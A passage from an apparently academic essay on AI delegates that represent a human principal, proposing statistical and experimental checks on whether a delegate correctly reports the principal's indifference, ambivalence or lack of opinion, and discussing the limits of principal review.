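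*AI YOU Town* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026) used conformal prediction in a digital twin that infers a 22-part profile of its user from conversation, including traits such as age and personality. The target was 90% coverage and the result was between 92.1% and 97.6%, so the prediction sets may have been somewhat larger than necessary. The sets show how uncertain the system is about the user's traits, but they don't show whether it can recognise her indecision.

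The guarantee holds only if new questions resemble the ones used to set the threshold, so a threshold based on Joan's answers about shopping offers no guarantee about zoning. It is also an average over all questions. In the 400-question example, sets that included all 320 of Joan's definite answers but only 40 of her 80 "don't know" answers would still reach 90% coverage. A developer can fix this averaging problem by calculating a separate threshold for each answer, using only questions to which Joan gave that answer. This often makes the sets larger, so their average size is worth publishing alongside the coverage.

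### A check for each kind of doubt

A delegate that correctly predicts that its principal will answer "don't know" may still be wrong about the reason. The checks below, one each for indifference, ambivalence and non-attitudes, are proposals and would need testing on real principals before anyone relied on them.

If the delegate reports that Joan is indifferent between two options, a researcher can check this with the small-improvement test. The researcher improves option A slightly and asks her to choose, then restores A and improves B instead. If she is indifferent, she will take the improved option both times. The researcher must let her answer "I still can't choose", because someone who was forced to pick and flipped a coin each time would choose the improved option both times in a quarter of cases. If she still can't choose after a larger improvement, she is probably undecided and the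 delegate was wrong. The test works better for job offers and building schemes than for opinions, which are harder to improve by a small amount.

For ambivalence, the delegate predicts how good Joan will rate the good side of the zoning rule and how bad she will rate the bad side. Joan then rates both sides without seeing the predictions. If the delegate reports that she is torn and predicts 4 and 4, but she answers 4 and 1, it has mistaken a supporter for someone with mixed feelings. The researcher should compare both ratings, not just a single score from Griffin's formula. Rating the two sides may make Joan notice a conflict, so the researcher should first ask how torn she feels.

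To check a reported non-attitude, the researcher asks Joan the same question and includes a "no opinion" option. If she takes a side anyway, that counts against the delegate. If she ticks "no opinion", that supports the report but doesn't prove it, since she may be tired or torn. The researcher can follow up by asking whether she had thought about the subject before. The researcher should also offer the option on questions where the delegate predicted a definite view, to find any non-attitudes the delegate missed.

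### Asking principals to review what was said

Showing Joan what her delegate said and letting her correct it would take less work. In Chan and colleagues' study, 42% of participants said they would prefer to monitor their twin's decisions, but the low revision rate on Habermolt suggests that people may not do so in practice.

Review by the principal is also least reliable when she is in doubt. If the delegate reports that "Joan supports the zoning rule", Joan will object if she firmly opposes it, but if she has no opinion she may approve the report, and a view the delegate made up is then recorded as hers. If Joan supports the rule but is hiding this from her neighbours, she has a reason to approve a false report that she is undecided.

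Researchers could measure how often people approve whatever they see. They would randomly split a group in half, show one half the statement "you support the rule" and the other half "you oppose the rule", and ask each person whether the statement was accurate. If 70% of the first half and 60% of the second said yes, at least 30% of the group would probably have approved whichever statement they saw. The researchers would have to explain the experiment afterwards and make sure none of the statements reached the city.

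A delegate can make review more useful by asking for Joan's answer before showing its own, and by quoting the part of her interview that it relied on, though often there will be nothing to quote. In Park and colleagues' interviews, people stated their answer outright for only 2% of the survey's questions about political attitudes and voting, and stated or implied it for 26%. A delegate required to quote the interview would have to admit that it was guessing on the other 74%.
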